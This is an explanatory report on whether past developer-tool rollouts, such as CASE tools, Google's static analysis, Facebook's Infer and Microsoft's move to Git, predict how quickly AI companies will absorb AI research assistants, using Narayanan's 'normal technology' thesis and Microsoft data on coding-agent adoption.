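# Do past developer-tool rollouts predict how fast AI companies will absorb AI research assistants?

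## What is the argument from earlier developer tools?

AI research assistants are AI systems that do parts of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. The companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (called "AI companies" here), use these assistants in their own work, and forecasters disagree about how soon this will speed up the research. Part of the disagreement is about what earlier developer tools show. Software companies have often needed years to get the full benefit of a new tool for their programmers, and some people infer that AI companies will need years to get the full benefit of AI research assistants.

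*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee at an AI company who used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments. Each environment is a practice task for a model, with a setting in which the model can act and a rule that scores what it did. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The employee could not have built nearly as many environments by himself.

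Most AI research assistants so far are coding agents, AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps with little human input. A coding agent works inside a codebase, which is all the code an organisation maintains, with its build systems and conventions. It often submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before merging it. Companies often measure output by counting pull requests, though merging more of them may not produce a better model. Much of AI research also happens outside the code, where people choose hypotheses, try to explain unexpected results and decide which experiments get computing time. When Toner and colleagues held their workshop in July 2025, AI systems seemed to help most with engineering.

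### From access to absorption

In a rollout, an organisation makes a tool available to its staff and gets them to use it. The first stage is access, when staff can open the tool. Next come first use and then routine use, when the tool is part of an ordinary week. Absorption comes later, when the organisation has rearranged its work around the tool and the change is visible in its output. Adoption is the share of people who use a tool, or the share of their work they do with it, so it covers only first use and routine use.

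These stages can be very far apart. OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had been out for around a year when Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed them in a 2025 conversation published by O'Reilly. Citing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he said that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users had been using them on a given day.

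By August 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, put its use at only 0.5–3.5% of work hours and the gain in labour productivity at 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the productivity range are exactly a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the productivity gain was probably calculated from hours and an assumed time saving, not measured directly.

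Inside AI companies the early stages are short. Toner and colleagues report that researchers there often start using a new model before its public release, and that many technical staff spend a large fraction of their time working with AI tools. Absorption remains in dispute, and showing that a task got faster does not settle it. Anthropic says that its security engineers use its coding agent, Claude Code, to trace faults during incidents, and that problems which once took 10–15 minutes of manual scanning now take a third of that, a saving of perhaps seven to ten minutes each time. Whether such savings bring Anthropic's next model any sooner depends on what else was delaying it.

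### The argument in premises

The argument below is a reconstruction. The nearest published statement is a comparison that Toner and colleagues attribute to some observers, for whom AI tools in a human-run workflow resemble modern programming languages in place of machine code, or spreadsheets in place of paper. That puts AI research assistants in the same family as earlier developer tools. A forecast needs more steps:

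1. Earlier developer tools took years to change what software companies produced, even where the companies were very good at software.
2. Most of the delay came from people and organisations. Engineers had to learn the tool, teams had to change their workflow, reviewers had to work out how far to trust the results, and somebody had to integrate the tool with existing systems.
3. AI research assistants meet the same causes of delay inside AI companies, at something like the same strength.
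4. So AI companies will take years to absorb AI research assistants.

The conclusion depends on the words "at something like the same strength", which are easy to leave out. Engineers at an AI company do have to learn how to use a coding agent. But if learning, workflow, trust and integration each delay them a tenth as much as they delayed earlier companies, a five-year delay becomes six months.

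The delay in benefiting from earlier developer tools may have come from poor early versions rather than from companies' habits, with companies benefiting once the tools became good. In that case, a forecaster should watch the capability of AI research assistants and can mostly ignore the habits of the companies. Both the length of the earlier rollouts and the reason for the delay probably differ from tool to tool.

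High usage figures don't refute the conclusion, because most of them measure adoption and the conclusion is about absorption. The conclusion also allows for gains along the way, since a partly absorbed tool can still be valuable. It is a little ambiguous, because the assistants keep changing and any particular one will be obsolete before a rollout of several years ends. The sensible reading is that there will be a persistent lag between what the best available assistants could do for a company and what the company actually gets from them.

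### Where the reasoning comes from

The argument draws on "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. Although they call AI "normal", they expect it to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but to take decades to transform the economy. They attribute the slow spread of such technologies to "the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The IMF (2025) likewise expects that AI, like steam, electricity and information technology, will need new kinds of organisation before it delivers its full potential.

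Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to economic effect into four stages. The examples and measures in the table below come from Narayanan's slides, and the last column matches each stage to the steps of a rollout inside one company.

| Stage | Example from software | Measure | Nearest step inside one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | None yet |
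| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool improves people's work | Access |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | First use and routine use |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each team or person | Economic indicators | Absorption |

The match in the last row is loose because adaptation covers whole industries, and sometimes their laws. For example, Narayanan explicitly speculates that software development might move from software companies to the organisations that use the software. An AI company could absorb its AI research assistants without any such change, so "decades" for adaptation does not imply decades for absorption at one company.

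Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric power source but changed nothing else, and they gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which factories began to do in the 1920s. Owners could then deliver power wherever it was needed, so they could build lighter, single-storey factories and lay them out around the assembly line. Narayanan says this took 40 years to work out and required new ways of training, hiring and firing workers, as well as new labour laws.

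To explain the delay, the economic historian Paul David, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, points to the need to work out the details for many kinds of industrial plants in many places. Only that work could produce enough architects and electrical engineers experienced in the new approach.

David's explanation somewhat weakens the parallel with AI companies. The 40 years include both the time one factory needed to reorganise and the time know-how needed to spread across an economy, but only the first matters for a forecast about AI companies. There are few such companies, and they already employ many of the people who understand the tool best. Narayanan doesn't say how long a single well-run plant took to go from its first motor to a new layout, which would be the most useful figure here.

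### What Narayanan claims about software, and about self-improvement

Narayanan restated the position in a 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference, transcribed in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said that software engineers have taken up coding agents unusually quickly and have moved from casual experiments to more disciplined ways of working with them. But in his view, adaptation takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering.

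Narayanan's case rests partly on the claim that writing code was never most of the job. He splits software work into deciding what to build, executing it (coding and debugging) and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. Execution was perhaps a third of the total. If agents make that third three times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole job goes $1/(2/3 + 1/9) \approx 1.3$ times as fast. Even if execution took no time, the job would go only 1.5 times as fast. He thinks deciding and delivering are arguably growing as coding shrinks, which would reduce the gain.

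This arithmetic gives the most a company can gain if the rest of the work stays the same, but absorbing a tool largely means changing the rest of the work. The one-third share also comes from commercial software, where engineers spend time on customers' requirements and systems. AI researchers decide and check different things, so the split for them could be quite different.

Narayanan also has evidence on trust. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, so a company could hand over those tasks and stop checking the results. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, so someone would have to check everything. Agent benchmarks typically give both agents the same score. His team measured ten to twelve aspects of reliability in models that three leading AI companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically over that period, but reliability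 rose by only five or ten percentage points. This supports the premise that an old cause of delay recurs with the new tools, although the team did not test agents at work inside an AI company.

In the keynote, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones again. He had sounded firmer in the earlier conversation with O'Reilly, when he said that he and Kapoor did not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to the usual patterns. A September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, falls somewhere in between. The main text extends the thesis to AI that improves itself, but a footnote adds the caveat that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives.

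So the hedge has moved from a footnote to the opening of a keynote, but the practical conclusion has changed much less. Narayanan still holds that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, because the remaining obstacles are outside the laboratory: clinical trials that take 10–15 years, regulation, and professional knowledge that nobody has written down for a model to learn. He accepts that near-term self-improvement could greatly improve aspects of AI that are easy to check, such as speed and efficiency. That is a large concession for a forecast about AI companies, since much of their research is aimed at such improvements.

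His claim was always chiefly about the economy outside AI companies. "And I don't mean the AI companies," he told O'Reilly, when explaining whose habits and business models set the pace. Anyone who applies the thesis inside AI companies is extending it, and has to ask which obstacles also apply there. Learning, workflow, trust and integration plausibly do, but clinical trials mostly don't. Nor does the shortage of data about other industries, because AI companies can record their own research as they do it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay on the thesis, makes the more basic objection that gradual effects would not by themselves show that AI belongs with past technologies. That is a dispute about the reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one, and developer tools are only one candidate.

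### The contrary forecast

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, expected much faster adoption in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, which he wrote for Hyperdimensional in early 2026. He said that America's leading AI companies had already begun to automate large parts of their research and engineering, and he predicted that within a year or two their effective workforces would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, almost all of them AI agents.

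Ball asks his readers to grant that AI research consists largely of tasks like optimising software and designing and testing experiments, that much of this work reduces to software engineering, that models are reaching high levels of human competence, and that the companies' leaders and staff are sincere about their goal of automating research and about how much of their code AI already writes. All four premises are reasonable, but none of them concerns how long an organisation takes to adapt to a tool. Someone who accepts the argument from developer tools could therefore grant all four and still expect a delay.

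Ball is cautious about how much automation would speed up research. He cites an estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that each company's human researchers improve the efficiency of its algorithms by about 400% a year. If gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many would raise that to 4,000%, but Ball thinks this is unlikely. They might instead raise it to 800%, or only to 480%. The same amount of automation could therefore have very different effects on the pace of research.

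Ball also names obstacles. Models had trouble running experiments reliably over several days, and often failed altogether to come up with interesting hypotheses. If computing power stays scarce, people will keep arguing about who gets it, and Ball expects such office politics to be much harder to automate than coding. This is fairly close to the organisational friction that Narayanan describes. But Ball still expected at least a step change in the pace of AI progress during 2026, which conflicts with the argument from developer tools.

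### Three replies, and a test for them

Critics of the argument have three main replies, each of which picks out something that might set AI companies apart:

- AI companies build the tools they use, so their researchers know what the models are good at and, as Toner and colleagues point out, can develop and test new models with AI research in mind.
- Agents can adapt to a codebase, so that, in a possibility Steve Newman raises in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, AI might fit itself to the job where earlier technologies made people restructure the job.
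- The race to automate AI research is unusually intense, and Toner and colleagues expect competition to drive companies to automate their workflows as rapidly as they can.

Any new case differs from old ones in endless ways, and most of the differences do nothing to a forecast. A relevant difference is one that acts on something that slowed the old cases. It helps to settle in advance what would count as one, because Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast automation and people who expected slow automation could both explain away contrary evidence. Three questions do most of the work:

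1. Was the feature absent from the earlier cases? If earlier software companies had it and still took years, their delays already include its effect.
2. Does it act on a cause of the delay? Enthusiasm may get everyone to open a tool on the first day and leave the review of its output as slow as before.
3. How large is its observed effect? Suppose that integration accounted for one year of a four-year delay. A feature that abolished integration work would save a year at most, and less if engineers needed that year to learn the tool anyway.

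Narayanan and Kapoor's guide notes that people who took up the internet in the 1990s often waited years for computer prices to fall, whereas a new AI capability reaches its users almost at once. Instant access passes the first two questions, because it was absent from the earlier case and removes a real cause of delay. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor think it has probably made AI spread only slightly faster, since people still have to learn the tools and organisations still have to change. They don't measure the effect, so the third question remains open.

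## How long did earlier developer tools take to absorb, and what slowed them?

To estimate the size of a relevant difference, a forecaster needs to know how long earlier rollouts took and what slowed them. Few companies have published this information. The most useful accounts cover design tools that companies bought around 1990 and mostly left unused, bug-finding programs at Google and Facebook, and Microsoft's move of the Windows code to a new storage system. These rollouts faced quite different kinds of delay.

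### Tools that companies bought and did not use

Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools helped programmers design, write and test software, and "integrated" ones covered a project from start to finish. Kemerer (1992), in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption*, collected several surveys of how much organisations used the tools after buying them. In one, 70% of the tools and techniques were unused a year after introduction, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used but not to capacity. Another survey covered more than 200 leading organisations and found that under a quarter of staff used the front-end tools, which help with analysis and design. One organisation was not using 80–90% of the packages it had bought.

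Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, call this pattern, in which many firms acquire a technology but few deploy it widely, an assimilation gap. They compared CASE with two other tools of the same period, relational databases and fourth-generation languages, which are high-level languages meant to reduce the code a programmer has to write. They found a very pronounced gap for CASE and more moderate, though still significant, gaps for the other two. They advise dating a technology's spread from deployment wherever a large gap is possible, because sales figures overstate how far it has spread.

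Knowing that the tools worked was apparently not enough to get them widely adopted. *A Structural Model for CASE Adoption Behavior* (Rai and Patnayakuni, 1996) noted that adoption was still low and that some departments reported significant hurdles in spreading CASE even while they documented its advantages.

Kemerer's explanation is the learning curve. Teams are usually slower on their first project with a new tool than they were with the old one. Managers tend to expect no change at first and then a rise, so the early dip disappoints them, and they may abandon the tool before they see its benefits. One trade publication, *CASE Outlook*, told companies to plan for a 50% loss of productivity for six months, a return to the old level for the next six, and a gain of 30–50% after that. On those figures, a team loses three months of output in the first half-year and needs six to ten months of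 the later gains to make it up. A manager who reviewed the tool after a year would see only the loss, because the team breaks even 18 to 22 months after it starts.

Other estimates of how long the dip lasts vary widely. Kemerer cites one model in which productivity returns to its old level after about six months, another in which this takes more than a year, and a figure of more than two years for companies that combined tools from several vendors. In another survey, more than a third of users of back-end tools said they were fully proficient within one to two months. These are mostly informed guesses, because nobody had published quantitative data on the learning curve.

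Kemerer suggests that part of the disagreement comes from measuring learning in months when people learn by finishing projects. Many CASE tools were worth using only on large systems, which an average company builds rarely and slowly, so a team might wait years for its second attempt. The same amount of learning would take far less calendar time in a company whose projects last a week.

Some CASE tools assumed a particular method of designing software, so staff had to learn the method as well as the tool. The tools also differed a good deal in how well they supported people designing together. Some companies may therefore have left CASE tools unused because they weren't very good, rather than because staff were slow to learn them, and the usage surveys can't show which.

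### Google's three failed attempts at static analysis

Static analysis gives a better view of the causes, because two companies described what they changed and what happened next. A static analysis tool examines code without running it and warns about likely bugs. Google began with FindBugs, a tool for the Java programming language by two academics, William Pugh and David Hovemeyer. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, describe three attempts to fit it into engineers' work:

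1. **Dashboard, from 2006.** FindBugs ran over the whole codebase every night, and engineers could look up the results on a central page. It found hundreds of bugs, but the page saw little use. It lay outside the engineers' usual workflow, and they had trouble telling new problems from old ones.
2. **Bug reports.** A small team sorted the new warnings by hand and filed reports on the most important. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a company-wide "Fixit" week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings and filed reports on 1,746, but fixed only 640. That is 16% of the warnings they reviewed and under 7% of the total.
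3. **Comments in code review.** FindBugs ran on each proposed change and posted its warnings where the author and reviewer were already discussing it. Google dropped this in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. Unhelpful warnings had cost FindBugs the engineers' confidence, and because individuals could adjust their own settings, colleagues could see different warnings on the same code.

In January 2018, twelve years after the dashboard, FindBugs was still available at Google only as a command-line tool that few engineers used.

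Static analysis as a whole did much better at Google when teams built it into the compiler. Engineers can't avoid the compiler, because it translates their code into a form that a computer can run. Google's team for Clang, a C++ compiler, ran each new check over the entire codebase and fixed every existing instance of the problem. It then turned the check on as an error that stops code from compiling, because it had found that engineers ignored warnings. Another team copied this approach for Java with Error Prone. An internal program split the repairs into small changes and sent each to the engineers who owned that code. When Google surveyed the recipients, 57% were happy to have received a fix, 41% were neutral and 2% were unhappy.

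Google built Tricorder to show warnings during code review about problems too uncertain or too minor to stop a build. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues described it in *Tricorder* in 2015. By January 2018 it was analysing about 50,000 proposed changes a day, and most of Google's software engineers were using static analysis daily. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" on more than 5,000 warnings a day, compared with about 250 "Not useful" clicks.

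FindBugs had also posted its warnings in code review, so the location can't be the whole explanation. Tricorder also differed in how its team tried to keep developers' trust. The team allowed settings only for a whole project, so everyone working on the same code saw the same warnings. It disabled any analyser that got too many "Not useful" clicks until the author improved it. It counted any warning that a developer saw but did not act on as an "effective false positive", even if the bug was real, and required each analyser to keep these below 10%. A warning that nobody understood therefore counted as the tool's failure, and the analyser's author had to reword it.

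### The same warnings at a different moment

In 2013 Facebook bought Monoidics, a startup whose static analysis tool became Infer. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) explains that the team first ran Infer once a night over the Android app's code, looked through the results by hand, and assigned 20–30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team thought that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false.

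The team then switched Infer on in code review. When a developer submitted a change, Infer analysed it, typically within 15–20 minutes, and posted its warnings as comments beside those of the human reviewers. Developers now fixed more than 70% of the reported issues, even though the analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed. A post by Facebook puts the share fixed at around 80%.

Facebook's developers gave two reasons why warnings about old code were harder to act on than warnings in code review. First, a warning about old code meant stopping their current work and relearning how that code worked, whereas in code review they already had the change in mind. Second, warnings about old bugs often went to the wrong person, perhaps because the engineer who wrote the code had left, while a bug in a new change was nearly always relevant to the person who made it.

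The switch also changed which bugs developers saw. The nightly run listed bugs anywhere in the app, while the review comments covered only those that a change had just introduced. Old bugs have already survived testing and use, so they tend to matter less. At Google, engineers judged 74% of the issues they saw at compile time to be real problems, compared with 21% of those in code already in the codebase. Some of Infer's jump from near zero to 70% therefore probably came from showing developers more important bugs, and the nightly trial covered only a few dozen issues. But these factors are unlikely to explain most of such a large change.

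Poor early versions of the tools, which the original argument raised as an alternative explanation for companies' slowness, seem to explain little of the delay with Infer. The number of bugs Infer could find did not change when developers began fixing them, so a forecaster tracking that number would have missed the shift. Google's experience also supports this, since its widely used analyses were relatively simple and, as of 2018, it had not made more sophisticated ones a priority.

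Still, the better workflow was possible only if the tool was capable enough. Infer could take more than an hour to analyse an entire app, which is too long for it to comment during a review. It could comment in time only because it summarises each procedure separately and doesn't have to reanalyse the whole codebase after every change. Both companies' experience roughly fits a threshold model, in which a tool has to be fast and accurate enough to use within the workflow, and extra capability has little effect until the tool is used there.

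Both companies also got results without asking much of their engineers, who kept compiling and reviewing code as before. The tool teams changed their approach instead, spending years learning where engineers welcomed warnings. At Google, they also fixed old code themselves before turning on a check.

An urgent need could speed up adoption. Facebook's researchers began work on an analysis called RacerD in early 2016, to catch errors that arise when parts of a program run at the same time. Ten months later, engineers on the Android app asked for it because they were about to restructure the app in a way that risked those errors. The researchers had planned to launch a more ambitious tool a year later, but they cut its scope and delivered it early. Developers made over 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018. The fix rate was about 50%, lower than Infer's general rate, but developers said they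 valued the reports because such errors are hard to debug.

Facebook rolled out Zoncolan, its in-house tool for finding security flaws in its website code, more deliberately. Security engineers, who could tolerate more false alarms, used it first. The team then moved each category of warning into ordinary code review once it produced few enough false alarms. After more than two years, only about a third of the categories had moved, yet Zoncolan was already detecting 43.3% of Facebook's severe security bugs. A company can evidently benefit greatly from a tool well before its rollout is finished.

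### Two years of preparation and seven weeks of rollout

Microsoft's move of Windows to Git was almost the opposite, with a long preparation and a very short rollout. Git is a source control system, which stores code and records every change to it. It normally copies a project's entire history to each engineer's machine, which was unworkable for Windows because the code had about 3.5 million files and took up about 300 gigabytes in Git.

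*Scaling Git (and some back story)* (Harry, 2017) dates Microsoft's decision to overhaul its engineering tools to "a couple of years" before February 2017. Brian Harry, the vice president in charge, recalls that the arguments over source control were ferocious and that the company made its decision without reaching consensus. His team then tried at least two approaches that failed, one of which took six months. About a year before his post, they started again and built GVFS, a layer beneath Git that downloads a file only when an engineer needs it.

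Microsoft's *The largest Git repo on the planet* (2017) reports that a few hundred engineers were using the system in early February. About 2,000 more switched on March 22, another 1,000 on April 22 and another 300–400 on May 12, bringing the total to about 3,500 of roughly 4,000 engineers. The remaining teams had deadlines and were looking for a good time to switch.

To check whether engineers were still getting work done, Microsoft added up code submissions in the old and new systems. The total stayed reasonably steady through the switch, which rules out a disastrous drop in output but doesn't show a gain. A survey two weeks into the rollout drew 251 responses from the first 2,000 engineers. Satisfaction was middling, and the main complaint was slow commands. Some commands got slower as engineers opened more of the codebase, so the team had to redesign part of the system after nearly everyone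 had switched to it. In this report's terms, Microsoft had mostly finished adopting the system by then but had not yet absorbed it.

Microsoft's earlier tool, Team Foundation Version Control, shows why the preparation mattered. Much of the company adopted it, but it never made progress with the biggest teams, including Windows and Office. Harry thinks this was partly because migration would have taken those teams a great deal of effort and the new system wasn't different enough to justify it.

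The table puts the cases side by side. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Case | Start | Dated usage | First measured effect | Main causes of delay | Did the adopter build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE tools, many companies | Varies | One year in: 70% of tools unused, 5% in wide use | Typically no gain on the first project | Learning the tool and its method; perhaps weak tools | No |
| FindBugs, Google | 2006 | January 2018: few engineers | May 2009: engineers fixed 640 of 3,954 reviewed warnings | Poor fit with workflow; lost trust | No, but it built the integration |
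| Compiler checks and Tricorder, Google | – | January 2018: most engineers, daily | – | Clearing old bugs; regaining trust | Mostly |
| Infer, Facebook | 2013, by acquisition | – | Near-zero fix rate, then over 70% in code review | Poor fit with workflow | No, it bought the maker |
| Zoncolan, Facebook | 2017 or earlier | – | 43.3% of severe security bugs detected | Reducing false alarms | Yes |
| Git for Windows, Microsoft | About 2015 (decision); March 2017 (first large wave) | May 2017: about 3,500 of 4,000 engineers | Steady volume of code submissions | Making Git work at that scale | It built GVFS, but not Git |

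The last column is too mixed to settle whether a company absorbs its own tools faster.

### How developers find out about tools

Companies sometimes lose time because engineers don't know a tool exists. *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI* (Henley, 2026) summarises two studies from before coding agents, both led by the software researcher Emerson Murphy-Hill. In 2011, he and Gail Murphy reported that developers considered watching a colleague use a tool to be one of the best ways to discover it, but according to the title of their paper, this happens infrequently.

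The other study, from 2019, examined a newsletter about tools and good practice that Google employees write and post in the company's restrooms. Murphy-Hill and his co-authors found that it was effective at getting developers to try new tools. Peers still matter with the newest tools. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) found that first use of these agents at Microsoft spread mainly through social networks.

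Henley connects such findings to the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, in which each person adopts something once enough others have. If $r_t$ is the share of people who have adopted by time $t$, and $F(x)$ is the share whose threshold is at most $x$, then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t).$$

Suppose each member of a ten-person team will try a tool once a certain number of colleagues are using it, and that these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, which persuades the next, and eventually all ten use it. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first person, and adoption would stop at 10%. Nearly identical teams can therefore differ widely in how much they use the same tool, which is a reason to be careful about judging a tool's value by its usage.

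Discovering a tool only leads a company to try it, so discovery doesn't explain much of the delay in the cases above. Hundreds of Google's engineers spent a week on FindBugs warnings in 2009 and still didn't adopt the tool. When Google put checks into the compiler and code review by default, engineers didn't have to discover them.

### A common measure of speed

Accounts of rollouts tend to report usage at whatever dates were convenient. To compare them, it helps to assume that adoption follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its ceiling:

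$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_{50})}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of eventual users who have adopted by time $t$, $t_{50}$ is the date at which it reaches half, and $k$ sets the speed. Rearranging gives a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = k\,(t - t_{50})$$

The left-hand side is about −2.2 when the share is 10%, exactly 0 at 50% and about +2.2 at 90%. Rising from 10% to 50% therefore takes as long as rising from 50% to 90%. If a share rises from 10% to 50% in 12 months, $k$ is $2.2/12 \approx 0.18$ per month, and the full rise from 10% to 90% takes 24 months.

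For any two dated shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a time $\Delta t$ between them, the 10–90% time is

$$T = \frac{4.39\,\Delta t}{\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}}.$$

If "a few hundred" engineers in early February means 300, Git's share rose from 7.5% of the 4,000 engineers to 87.5% on May 12, 98 days later. This gives a 10–90% time of about 97 days.

The 10–90% time can also be estimated when some data are missing. Harry writes that use of Team Services, the online system Microsoft chose as the hub for its engineering tools, grew from a couple of thousand people inside the company to over 50,000 in a year. He doesn't say how many people might eventually use it, but the 10–90% time is roughly a year whether that number is 60,000 (about 11 months) or 100,000 (about 14 months).

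Adoption speed can't be calculated for computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, even though they are the strongest example of slow adoption. Kemerer's figures come from different surveys with different denominators, and the only one with a clear date counts tools rather than people. Adoption speed can't be calculated for FindBugs either, because its use stalled. A stalled rollout follows a logistic curve with a very low ceiling, rather than a slow one. Fitting a curve that ends at 100% would estimate how many years FindBugs needed to reach a level of use it was never going to reach.

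Even where the measure works, it captures only adoption. The three-month figure for Git doesn't show how long Windows engineers took to become more productive with it, or whether they did.

### Were the earlier rollouts slow?

Whether the Git rollout counts as slow depends heavily on the starting point. It took seven weeks from the first large wave to the third, a bit over a year from the start of work on GVFS, and more than two years from the decision to overhaul the tools. Google's static analysis took up to twelve years measured from the FindBugs dashboard, and clearly less measured from Tricorder.

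Absorption times are short when measured from the first version that really worked, but that date can only be identified in hindsight. In 2006 FindBugs already worked and found real bugs, and a Google engineer would have had little reason to think that static analysis was still years from daily use. Someone forecasting the use of a new tool today can't tell from its abilities alone whether a company is starting a quick rollout or is in the middle of a long search for the right way to use it.

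The speeds are harder to compare because some rollouts were mandatory and others voluntary. Windows engineers had to switch, since a team can't easily keep its code in two places. Google's managers typically did not require anyone to use static analysis, but engineers had no real choice when a failed check kept their code from compiling. CASE tools, by contrast, could go unused. When a company can make a tool unavoidable, the speed of adoption depends on the company's schedule, so fast adoption mainly shows that the company was ready to force the change.

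The evidence also suffers from selection bias. The people who built or rolled out the tools at Google, Facebook and Microsoft wrote the accounts of them, and companies have little reason to publicise a tool that nobody used. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues say that many attempts to introduce static analysis into an organisation fail. Leaving out failed rollouts, which never finish, makes the typical time look shorter than it was. The CASE surveys at least cover many companies, but researchers probably studied CASE partly because it was so disappointing.

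The argument's first premise is that earlier tools took years to change what software companies produced. The most serious gap in the evidence is that none of these accounts measures a whole company's output. They count fixed bugs, code submissions and people with access. Randomised trials would be better evidence because they can separate a tool's effect from other changes, but trials of AI coding tools have given conflicting results. Murphy-Hill and colleagues list field experiments that found no significant change in merged pull requests and one that found a significant increase. Even a clear result would mostly show an early effect on individuals, not how long a company takes to reorganise.

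So "slow" describes only some of the cases. It fits CASE and Google's first five years with FindBugs, but not Infer once Facebook had moved it into code review, or Git once GVFS worked. The second premise, that most of the delay came from people and organisations, also needs revising. Ordinary engineers' habits were a large part of the trouble with CASE. At Google and Facebook, the delay came more from finding a form of the tool that suited those habits, and at Microsoft it came from a hard technical problem and an argument over which system to choose. How long a company needs for that kind of work depends at least as much on its tool builders as on its users.

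## Do coding agents spread through ordinary software companies in the same way?

By 2026 researchers could measure how coding agents had spread through ordinary software companies. These companies use the same kind of tool as AI companies, but they mostly don't train the underlying models and aren't racing to automate research, so their rollouts are a fair guide to how much difference the tool makes by itself. Microsoft is only a loose fit, because it owns GitHub, which makes one of the two agents in its rollout.

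### Trying an agent and keeping it

Murphy-Hill and colleagues used activity logs to follow tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January 5 to April 29, 2026. The engineers had access to two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which take typed instructions in a terminal. An older Copilot had been available in their code editors for several years.

They treated first use and retention as separate outcomes. For first use, they estimated the odds each week that each person who had not yet opened Copilot CLI would open it. For retention, they looked only at engineers who had opened it, and counted them as retained if they used it on at least 5 of the first 14 days, roughly half the working days. They left out engineers with access to Claude Code, who already had an agent and so faced a different choice. Microsoft also knew who could have tried the tool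 and didn't, which researchers can't tell from public code.

Colleagues' use of Copilot CLI was the best predictor of whether an engineer would try it. The table compares engineers whose colleagues had used it in the previous two weeks with engineers whose colleagues had not.

| Who was already using it | Odds of first use | Odds of retention |
|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter of the people the engineer trades code reviews with | +54% | Similar rise |
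| More than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager | +216% | +66% |
| The engineer's direct manager | +82% | +22% |

These are changes in odds, so they sound larger than they are. If an engineer had a 2% chance of trying the tool in a given week, a 216% rise in the odds would make it about 6%. The study can't separate influence from similarity, since engineers who like new tools may work near each other. A manager who uses the tool may also be telling the team to use it.

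Engineers who had used the older Copilot had 49–83% higher odds of trying the new one, depending on how much they had used the older one. But their odds of staying with the new one were 12–15% lower than those of engineers who had not used the older one. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers had a familiar tool to go back to. The effect is small, but it counts against the idea that experience with one generation of AI tools makes people more likely to keep using the next. Engineers who had been opening two or more pull requests a week had 31% higher odds of staying than those who had opened none, while seniority and years at the company made little difference.

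A count of first users would therefore overstate adoption at Microsoft, much as sales figures did for CASE tools. The retention measure can also overstate lasting use, because it covers only two weeks. An engineer who used Copilot CLI heavily in January and dropped it in February would still count as retained.

### Did Microsoft's engineers produce more?

To estimate the effect on output, Murphy-Hill and colleagues took engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5–11 and predicted how many pull requests they would have merged without it. They based this prediction on 15 months of earlier data on these engineers and on others who never used either agent. Over the next 115 days, the early users merged 24.0% more than predicted (95% interval: 14.5–33.7%).

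This method removes the effect of anything that affects both groups, such as a holiday, but not of anything that affects only the early users, who chose to start. A check that treated October 6, 2025 as the start of the rollout found a change of −1.1%, so the early users had not already been pulling ahead. The check would miss it if some engineers picked up the tool in January because they had a lot of coding due then. The analysis also covered only engineers who had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout. The 24% is therefore a better estimate for keen, active engineers than for a whole company.

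The gain lasted throughout the study. It was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, but the uncertainty intervals overlap so much that the difference may be noise.

The study also compared each engineer's weeks with and without the tools. Engineers merged 15.0% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50.1% more in weeks when they used one on five or more. Some of that difference probably comes from how much time they had for coding, since an engineer with a week of meetings has less time to write code and less reason to open an agent.

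The same kind of comparison gave a gain of 24.9% for Copilot CLI and 11.4% for Claude Code. This is the least trustworthy result. All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns the maker of Copilot CLI, though they disclose this and say they were under no explicit pressure. Different engineers used the two tools, perhaps for different work. The authors also find the ranking surprising because developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code.

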